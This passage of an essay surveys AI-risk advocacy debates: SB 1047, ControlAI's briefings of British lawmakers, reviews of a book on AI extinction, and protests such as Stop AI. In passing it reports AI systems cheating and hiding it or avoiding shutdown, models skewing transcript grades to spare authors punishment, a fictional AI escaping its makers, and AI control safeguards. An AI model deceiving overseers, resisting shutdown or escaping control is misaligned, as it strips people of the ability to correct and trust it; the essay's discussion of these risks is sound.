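Later remarks were just as ambiguous. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on his podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Cruz's dismissive manner discouraged some of Soares's friends, but Soares was pleased that Cruz had raised the subject at all. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and come to dominate the United States through AI. Soares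 counted this as progress too, and it was, because Vance was no longer discussing competition between companies. But Vance had taken the danger seriously and still had a reason to keep going, which is why the treaty proposals put so much effort into China's participation and into verification.

Shlegeris thought Soares was wrong about SB 1047, because a more restrictive version would have been easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it, and who he thought probably persuaded Newsom to veto it, surely would not have. He also believed the bill itself would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell well short of what he wanted. He attributed the new openness in Washington almost entirely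 to better AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described lawmakers at one House hearing showing an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Either better AI or a few months of blunt briefings could explain so quick a change.

Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at a danger that scientists and industry leaders had described, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. As he remembered it, he had told the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, and would matter more if it did pass. He admitted that hindsight might have improved his memory. He thought the actual bill did somewhere between no good and real harm. It might, he thought, have helped turn Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened the position of Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. He also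 suspected that it spread the false ideas that nobody can talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that annual reports would largely solve the problem.

Soares noted that the staffers in Washington had encouraged him to write a book in 2023, and that the dinner took place before OpenAI announced its o3 model and before DeepSeek's breakthrough, two events that made AI progress hard to ignore. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek. But he thought stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had done at least as much to change it as rising capabilities, and that people who presented such findings bluntly to members of Congress deserved much of the credit.

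Soares largely granted that a blunter bill would have been harder to pass, so the two men disagreed less about the bill's chances than the exchange suggests. If the aim was to get a law, Shlegeris has the stronger argument. Soares's case depends on the bill's effect on debate, and his evidence for that effect is weak. His explanation of the change in Washington is also hard to separate from Shlegeris's, because the cheating and the resistance to shutdown came from increasingly capable systems, and advocates had few such examples to show people a few years earlier.

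Soares's friend eventually shifted a little. The friend had been advising him on which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking [their] model of where things are in the overton window". But the friend was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because the fact that courage worked in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023, when they were drafting the bill.

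### ControlAI's briefings in the British parliament

ControlAI has tried blunt messaging on far more politicians than Soares did. It began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024, with no contacts in parliament, and asked each of them to sign a statement that mentions extinction. Staffers and members of parliament who saw the draft had all warned its policy adviser, Leticia García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." Her earlier account of the work, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met had signed by May 2025. Her later one, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, puts the number of signatories at more than 100 by February 2026.

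Experienced people predicted that the word would drive politicians away, but a large number from several parties signed anyway. This is probably the best evidence for the second step of Soares's argument. García Martínez counts public support, introductions to colleagues and offers to sponsor events as success, but not politeness, because parliamentarians rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

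She also advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because an advocate from a campaign group lacks the authority to make it convincingly. Instead, she quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of people who signed it. Some lawmakers reading the names remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains why such people are worried. Soares recommends something similar when he tells readers to ask a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates don't. But ControlAI's success owes a good deal to the earlier restraint of the statement's drafters, who left out any probability or policy.

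The statement ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign is also more modest than the book. It says that experts have called for reducing the risk of extinction and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it gives no probability and does not ask for a ban. The campaign therefore shows that advocates can name extinction to politicians and win their support, which is a good part of what Soares recommends. It is much weaker evidence about how politicians respond to claims that extinction is nearly certain, or to advocates who open with a demand for prohibition. García Martínez herself tells advocates that competence earns more trust than sounding sure.

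lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Both belong to an organization that works with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They found that about 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already given their support signed after a meeting. About three full-time advisers did the work, and the writers judged the campaign among the fastest of its kind. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians.

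The novelty of the issue, which the comparison counts as a handicap, may also have helped, because no party had yet taken a position on superintelligence that its members would have to defy. Nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers on milder concerns, so the figures cannot show that talk of extinction did better than talk of deepfakes or biological weapons would have. The share who signed rose from a third to nearly half while ControlAI kept the same message. García Martínez credits some of the growth to lawmakers introducing colleagues and following people they trusted. She also mentions public anger over sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

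Some lawmakers have since gone further than the statement. García Martínez reports that members of parliament called for a prohibition on superintelligence in December 2025, and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the following month. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. When lgonza's assessment appeared, the campaign had not changed any law and had reached few of the people who could change one. The assessment found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters over five quarters, and about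 one with ControlAI.

Not all of the campaign's supporters want what Soares wants. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the effort in parliament and speaks of superintelligence as an existential threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would mean the government recognizing superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat and putting guardrails in place. She also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI, so that the country would no longer depend on American and Chinese models.

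## The case for measured claims and smaller demands

Many people who argue against near-certain claims and a ban are very worried about AI themselves. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, wrote a short, critical review of the book, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI attacked in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments, MacAskill called the current situation crazy and described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". He thought several colleagues shared his general outlook but were less optimistic. On a podcast, he put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent.

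MacAskill wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. Researchers and governments could take many measures that would each help a little, and he thinks people should now push for most of them, starting with the easy ones. These include ways to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would take over AI research and greatly speed it up. He is also happy for governments to monitor computing power. His best guess is that fully automated research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, though he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump. He suspects this forecast explains much of his optimism.

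MacAskill disagrees most sharply with advocates of a ban about what should happen now. He changes his mind about whether faster AI development is currently good or bad, but in 2025 he leaned toward thinking it mildly good. He reasoned that if the intelligence explosion began sooner, a shortage of computing power would slow it more, and society would recognize the danger earlier.

MacAskill saw three ways the book could do harm. It could draw people away from the easier measures. It could lead them to accept bad trade-offs, such as centralizing AI development so tightly that a small group of humans could seize power. Or it could persuade them that they were doomed, because a decades-long international ban would never happen. He didn't think this last danger justified misleading anyone, and he was unsure whether the book's message was good or bad overall.

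One commenter replied that the easier wins weren't wins, because they would not get the risk below 50 percent, let alone to a comfortable 0.1 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20 percent and each of ten measures removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to about 12 percent. That would be a great achievement, but the risk would still be far higher than people accept when they board a plane. And if the measures would do nothing to stop a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, adding more of them would not help.

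A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who writes as Nomads Vagabonds argued for smaller demands on tactical grounds. The reviewer said that people who expect an apocalypse should compromise, propose only what lies inside the Overton window, and pursue even a 1 percent reduction in risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that compromise makes sense only if the measures inside the window would substantially improve the odds. He is more optimistic about smaller changes than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book.

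### What the reviewers objected to

The book's critics made several complaints, and a reader can accept one without the others. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected to the certainty of the thesis. He thought nobody yet knew how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what would happen before anyone built a superhuman system. In the book's takeover story, an AI named Sable escapes its makers and starts a pandemic. Kraus thought the story also showed how people could hinder Sable. Companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. He found it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a major open problem in mathematics.

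Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus called such confidence premature, but added that even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.

*More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, focused more on the quality of the argument. Collier worries about superintelligence too, but she found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Her main example was fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. The book says that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argued that this is true only if earlier systems are too different for researchers to learn what they need from them, which would require a sudden jump. Yet the book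 discusses fast takeoff in just two sentences of its introduction and never defends it.

Collier also thought the authors used evidence selectively. They cite Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile to Roose, as an example of an AI developing strangely, but don't mention that companies have since made such behavior very rare. The book also emphasizes that developers grow modern AIs through training instead of writing them line by line. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had already reached the book's conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AIs line by line.

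Some sympathetic reviewers recommended the book for raising the alarm even though they doubted its main premise. Collier would not, because she thought the proposed controls on chips followed from a very specific picture of the danger. In that picture, a single AI improves itself until no other system can monitor or counter it. People who expect several AIs to grow stronger over some years have reason to support different research and policies.

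Mowshowitz replied that the book's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, and that even its story contains only a mild one. He pointed to a response by Max Harms, who explained that the authors expect researchers to learn a lot from current AIs, but nowhere near enough. Collier answered in the comments that gradual progress would give people several real attempts. Harms's clarification makes the book's position more consistent than she allowed, but the authors should have explained more fully why the lessons would fall so far short.

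*Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objected instead that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added new evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. When positive judgments led to punishment instead, the share fell to 3 percent. He thought this suggested that models might be starting to want things.

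Shlegeris liked the book more than he had expected. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called its first two parts the best available explanation for a general audience of why AI might pursue the wrong goals and how it might take over. He said he would happily recommend the book to lay readers, but he thought the third part, on what to do about the danger, ranged from okay to awful, and he might tell them to skip it.

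Shlegeris's main complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was that it moves back and forth between two claims. The narrower claim is that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. The broader claim is that everyone will die if anyone ever builds it. The broader claim follows from the narrower one only if nothing that changes in the meantime affects the outcome. Shlegeris expects powerful AI to exist for some time before superintelligence does, and expects researchers to gain a lot of experience with systems that misbehave. He thinks this period offers many chances to reduce the risk and that most of the effort should go into using them, so he prefers incremental measures to restrictions on clusters of chips.

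He would have fully supported the weaker claim that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that society should demand that AI developers show an extremely low probability of extinction, which they are not on track to do.

One commenter defended the part of the book that Shlegeris disliked. Shlegeris hopes that early AIs will help solve alignment, which the commenter described as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. The commenter also thought it unfair to fault the book for not answering the best versions of this plan, since Shlegeris admitted that hardly anyone had published them.

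Transformer's *Book Review* mostly criticized the book's writing and its effect on readers. The reviewer agreed that companies must at some point stop advancing toward superintelligence until someone can make it safe, and he thought the authors' demands were understandable given their beliefs. But he found the prose smug and tortuous, and thought it did not project competence. He also wished the authors had argued for their policies at greater length instead of describing them in the most shocking way possible. He said they did not need to dwell on bombing data centers, because all international agreements rest implicitly on military force. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, thought the only question that matters about a book's claim that everyone is going to die is whether it is right.

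### The credibility argument

Several of these complaints are part of a broader worry that when a speaker claims more than the evidence supports, people who know the subject will notice and stop trusting everyone who warns about the same danger. Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made part of this argument in a Twitter thread, writing that the book's language was self-assured but the evidence for imminent existential risk was "far from airtight". Mowshowitz, who disliked the thread, took him to be warning that confident speakers get dismissed.

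The reviews are good evidence that informed readers think the book claims too much. Kraus, Collier, MacAskill and Shlegeris share some of its authors' fears but found the central claim unproven. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the book overconfident, and so did Mowshowitz, who gave it a highly positive review.

But most of these readers kept engaging with the book's arguments. Shlegeris still recommended it, and Wildeford called it a "much-needed missing piece". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it deeply flawed but also listed points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved and very hard and that governments should be more concerned. Mowshowitz argues that eye-catching claims help in this way, by starting a discussion in which people can reject the full claim and endorse a milder one.

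Shlegeris gave a less encouraging account. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments often fail to persuade informed audiences, and that the two sometimes come across as "blowhards" to machine learning researchers, partly because they know little about experimental work. This is one well-placed person's impression, but it matters because the reviewers already knew the field well enough to tell its members apart, while an engineer or official who had heard only from Yudkowsky might not.

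The evidence that people then withdraw their trust from the whole field is very thin. MacAskill described a conversation in 2024 in which he tried to persuade someone to start giving. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and had enough money to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay was a big factor.

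This was one conversation, and MacAskill was guessing at the cause. By his account, the donor accepted the danger and was put off by the demand, not by exaggerated confidence, so the story supports the case for smaller demands better than the case for measured claims. Still, it shows that the loss could be large even if such reactions are rare, because a few people control a lot of money. One reader doubted that anyone who dismissed the idea of stopping AI took the risk seriously at all.

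Measured language can mislead too. MacAskill wrote in his review that the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important", but Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was more or less telling governments to sit back and let AI companies race. Bensinger told Shlegeris that the line about takeover risk had not stood out to him, and that it could have been a polite way of describing a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is at least a hundred times lower than the range MacAskill later gave.

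MacAskill said this was wrong, but conceded that he had worded one sentence badly and partly sympathized with the complaint that the review lacked alarm. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, though he still expected most readers to come away with a similar impression. Shlegeris disagreed, and thought the review was clear enough. Still, Bensinger, who works on AI risk professionally, had badly underestimated how worried MacAskill was.

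### How an audience affects the speaker's judgment

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris also argues that moderate work helps the people doing it to think more accurately. He writes that he spends much of his time trying to persuade staff at AI companies, who know a great deal about AI. If he bluffs, they notice and judge him harshly. If part of his argument is weak, they attack that part, and he can look for better evidence. He expects to change his mind in these conversations, and he can include every caveat he thinks necessary because sounding confident doesn't help him.

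By contrast, Shlegeris thought, people who campaign for costly restrictions mostly address officials, elites and the general public, who know little about AI and give it only brief attention. Campaigners therefore have to think about how to get their attention. Slogans work better than qualifications, and few listeners can tell when a detail is wrong. Shlegeris also makes specific requests of companies and can see whether they act on them. He thought campaigners had more trouble telling whether their professed supporters really agreed with them, though moderates had been fooled too. Campaigners often seemed to him sloppy and disconnected from reality.

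He cautioned that he had written the post in about 20 minutes and had not settled on an overall view. He said the advantage was not in itself a strong reason to think moderates had the right strategy. He was excited about many radical projects and could imagine working on some himself. He agreed that people who deal with AI companies can become too friendly toward them, and thought that working inside one carried substantial risks to a person's judgment.

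Shlegeris's evidence was his own experience and his impressions of other people. One commenter agreed with his point but thought the case for taking extinction seriously was strong enough that campaigners could win without saying anything misleading. A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning said the description did not match the activists he knew. But he also said he had struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies, and Shlegeris says such conversations keep him honest.

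Other readers thought a well-informed audience could also distort a person's judgment. Company staff will challenge only the assumptions they doubt, so someone who spends years persuading them may start to see the problem as they do. Friendship adds to the effect, because it is uncomfortable to believe that people you like are doing something terrible. Shlegeris counted it as an advantage that he could say his most provocative things in private, but one reader noted that outsiders then can't correct him.

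Another commenter described how experts can be too strict. When someone argues that superintelligence could lead to extinction, a claim nobody can yet test by experiment, a technical listener may find one unjustified detail, decide that the speaker doesn't know what they are talking about, and return to narrower questions. Such an audience catches bad arguments, but it can also teach speakers to avoid large questions that don't yet have precise answers.

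When a reader also asked for concrete results, Shlegeris named AI control, a set of safeguards meant to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. He said companies were researching it and planned, to some extent, to adopt it, and he cited Google DeepMind's safety plan. When someone objected that the idea was obvious and companies would probably have pursued it anyway, he said he and his colleagues had made a big difference to what companies were planning. So far this is evidence about plans, and it comes from someone who helped shape them.

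### Yudkowsky's reply and two old forecasts

Yudkowsky replied that people become known as moderates by believing things that sound moderate, whether or not they are true, and that anyone who follows the evidence away from the comfortable consensus gets called an extremist. He granted that some people become extremists for bad reasons, and accused the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of using a fallacious proof to justify a P(doom) of 99.9999 percent. Another reader objected that Yampolskiy might simply be saying what he believes.

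Yudkowsky chose two Open Philanthropy reports as examples of moderate error. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report used the computation done by biological systems, such as the human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the world. It then estimated when developers could afford that much, with a median date of around 2050. Joseph Carlsmith's report multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky said it had allowed only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which pursues goals on its own.

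Other commenters corrected Yudkowsky. Carlsmith's 80 percent was the chance that people would have strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, which would be highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain by acquiring power over humans. Cotra's report dated from 2020, not 2021 as he had written. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections and said he had been posting from his phone.

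The 80 percent figure also had little effect on Carlsmith's total. Treating that step as certain, with nothing else changed, would have raised his estimate only from 5 percent to about 6. The more serious criticism is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce too low a number, because a catastrophe could happen by a route the steps leave out. The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky about Carlsmith agreed with that criticism, and already did when the report came out.

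Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris had mostly been defending moderate strategies. The commenter, for example, held many political opinions outside the Overton window but voted for whichever party seemed less bad. Shlegeris added that his argument hardly applied to 2020, because few people were then pressing AI companies for specific safety measures. The two reports therefore don't test his claim about the benefits of arguing with company staff. In practice, though, a moderate strategy may lead to moderate beliefs if working with company staff gradually changes what a person believes, as several readers feared.

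Yudkowsky also thought people should have noticed at the time that both reports were foolish. One commenter objected that this was hindsight, since the questions had seemed confusing before the answers came in. The commenter thought people should give Yudkowsky credit for a correct prediction without accepting that it had been obvious. Someone defending Yudkowsky's view compared the reports to a mathematical proof that everyone accepts until somebody finds a counterexample. The defender argued that anyone who looked closely could have found the mistake, so it makes sense to ask why nobody did.

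Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and by 2026 her original date looked much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that a forecast centered on the 2050s was no longer plausible, and that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he also credited her report with predicting the current AI boom and recognizing that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. He thought contemporaries who had challenged its assumptions had mostly turned out to be wrong.

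Yudkowsky deserves some credit for saying publicly in 2021 that he expected AI well before 2050. But his forecast was closer to Cotra's than his scorn suggested. Cotra had given AI about a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040. One commenter supposed that Yudkowsky's median was about 2040, which would mean a 50 percent chance by then, and thought the difference was negligible in a forecast of this kind.

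Carlsmith's 80 percent estimate holds up fairly well. Collier notes that every major AI company now openly aims to build systems that form goals and carry out long-term plans, so the incentives Carlsmith forecast clearly exist. Giving 80 percent to something that happened is not a serious error. Nobody can yet check his 5 percent estimate, because it covers decades still to come.

Yudkowsky made large errors too. Collier points out that he doubted neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake, and that he expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. A wish to sound moderate can't explain those errors. It may help explain why Cotra's date was too late, but two reports that a critic chose afterwards are not enough to show a general pattern. Showing one would require comparing many forecasts made in advance, some by people who needed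 the approval of moderate colleagues and some by people who did not.

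## Whether AI safety should become a mass movement

Shlegeris tries to persuade the staff of AI companies, and ControlAI briefs lawmakers one at a time. Both methods depend on the people they convince being free to act, which protest organizers doubt. The organizers expect companies to keep racing as long as their rivals do, and politicians to side with a rich industry until enough voters object.

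### Protests, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. By May 2024, people calling for a pause had protested in 13 countries, according to Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024).

Stop AI began with two people who wanted to go further than PauseAI allowed. Morgan (2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, who had protested over climate change and abortion, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and that both wanted to use civil disobedience. Their group demanded a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). Its members blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. In early 2026 Reichstadter and another member were awaiting trial over protests at OpenAI's headquarters the previous February. Stop AI welcomed the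 trial because it would put the extinction threat before a jury of ordinary people. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage during a public event and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to appear.

Reichstadter had left Stop AI by then. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop at once. He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest he had attended put no pressure on anyone, and that people pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Several news outlets covered the strikes, but Morgan found that neither company responded.

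Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which asked for less. It wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, and to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes the group's proposed international agreement, which would let people keep using existing systems but stop companies everywhere, including in China, from training larger ones.

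The demands grew in the autumn. On 17 September, marchers in San Francisco called for a global treaty, urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit, and asked the city to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They passed the Dreamforce technology conference on its last day, and Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covers the rally there. On 14 November the group asked the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet five days later, and the group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report based on Agence France-Presse.

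PauseAI organized a march in London in late February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called it the biggest AI protest yet in Britain. PauseAI UK held another march later in the year, which Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covered.

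The most widespread protest came from outside the AI safety field. People from climate, civil rights and labor organizations launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026, and it called a national walkout for 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand federal regulation and a freeze on AI development.

| Date | Event | Attendance |
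|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 June 2025 | PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen, according to Transformer |
| A weekend in late February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day |
| A Saturday in March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | "Nearly 200" according to Trazzi; a few dozen to a couple of hundred according to Transformer |
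| Saturday 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 400 according to Financial Express; over 200 according to Hindustan Times |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen according to Torrez; "dozens" according to Africanews |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | National walkout, rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen, according to KQED |
| Saturday 14 November 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 150, according to Enikos |
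| A weekend later in 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | "Hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak |

As of the July march, no company had directly answered Stop the AI Race. On its website, the group cited a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis responded to the idea of a collective pause with "I think so". The interview came two months before the group's first march, so the marches cannot have prompted his answer. In September Trazzi said that industry leaders had already asked the American government for regulation, without success. That may be why his group addressed its later demands to governments.

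### Money, voters and captured insiders

The most concrete argument for a movement is the industry's political money. By the spring of 2026, the super PAC network Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's power unless it allied with constituencies that had power of their own. He said Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and the organized groups that take part will shape the result.

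Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, opposes building an AI safety movement, but he provides some of the best evidence that politicians respond to voters on AI. His *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* recounts how a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws was defeated in 2025. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition, and 99 senators voted to strike the measure. According to Leicht, the opposition succeeded because senators believed it was genuine.

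Organizers also worry that insiders come to see the problem as the companies do. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who once worked in environmental policy, says climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative. He complained that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys when all of them are in the same race. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a similar comparison in a survey of 17 AI safety experts. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong." Many of the 17 also thought the field was too insular.

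The fullest argument for mobilization came from Social Change Lab, a British protest research group whose founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) thought movements might be particularly well suited to a technology that changes fast and unpredictably, and could press companies and governments for the caution the public already wants. According to an AI-generated abstract of the report, civic safety groups receive less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding. Most of that funding pays for building AI, so the percentage reflects the size of the industry more than what a campaign needs.

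The lab's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, listed five things that movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It found AI safety short of nearly all of them. People were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", nothing had happened on the scale of Chernobyl, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings had dropped out of the news. The article's examples of successful resistance concerned narrower harms. Hollywood writers and actors struck over scripts and digital replicas, and Google employees got the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI in drone warfare. Both groups did work that their employers needed, which gave them leverage that marchers outside an office lack.

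In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the site Manifund, the lab's director described a "mobilization gap", in which majorities tell pollsters that they are worried about AI and want stronger regulation, but few people join a campaign. He said there was almost no empirical research on how to close it. De Simone says a pause is broadly popular and that his job is to turn that popularity into action. Even if he is right about the polls, he still has to overcome that gap.

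### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht published his post about two weeks before the book came out. He mainly objects to insiders and their funders creating a movement. He values the existing public support for AI regulation and thinks a manufactured movement would damage it.

He argues that most supporters of AI regulation are not worried about losing control of a superintelligence. To recruit them, he says, organizers would have to use very simple claims that appeal to fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. He considers the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an example of such a simple claim.

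The movement would then need a demand, and Leicht thinks AI safety can't supply one that lasts, because the policies that would help keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on training computation such as 10²⁵ operations, would have been fighting for something unworkable by 2025. Specialists can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but a movement's members often regard a new demand as a betrayal. Smaller requests, such as transparency rules, need less updating but don't excite anyone. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories might even make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept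 using them internally.

Leicht expects other causes, such as anger at corporations or data centers, to gradually take over the movement. With a populist presidential election likely in 2028, those causes would be easier to act on than a technical safety agenda. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that regulate AI but do little about its greatest dangers.

Leicht bases his argument about existing support on how officials interpret protest. A politician cares little about the votes of 5,000 activists but may see their protest as a sign that many other people agree. If funders turn out to have recruited and placed those activists, the protest is no longer good evidence of wider support, and opponents can dismiss genuine public concern too. Leicht says senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went. He thinks the campaign against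 the moratorium avoided being dismissed this way only because PauseAI's role was tiny compared with Bannon's.

A mass movement would also hurt experts, because few people outside the field can distinguish its factions, and a careful research group would be blamed for what the most extreme protesters did. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, but doubts that they would help if both groups shared funders. Two months after his post, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a Stop AI activist, and Transformer treated the incident as raising a question about AI safety activism in general.

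Events since then support only some of this. Within about six months, Stop the AI Race changed its demand from a conditional promise by chief executives to a global treaty, and about 150 people still came to its November rally. This is weak evidence against the claim that changing demands splits a movement, though such a small and committed group may be unusually flexible. Supporters of a ban could also address the problem of outdated limits by having the public demand that nobody build superintelligence and leaving specialists to revise the limits, as Yudkowsky proposed when he wrote that governments should lower the cap on computing power over time. Leicht would probably reply that such a general demand makes it easy for politicians to offer something weaker.

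### Whether to start with jobs, children and data centers

Leicht and McCoy agree that few people will march against extinction, but they draw opposite conclusions. McCoy thinks conversations about extinction among wealthy technology workers are "not the message" that brings hundreds of people to a protest. He would organize around jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these symptoms of a small set of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power, which he thinks people worried about extinction have also been fighting. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly argued that people worried about ethics and people worried about extinction should build power together because the same companies are the source of the harm that concerns each group.

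John Sherman worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He describes a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman would take up all of these concerns. He answers those who fear that extinction will get lost among them by saying that the field is stuck as it is. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so the issue may never reach the legislative agenda on its own.

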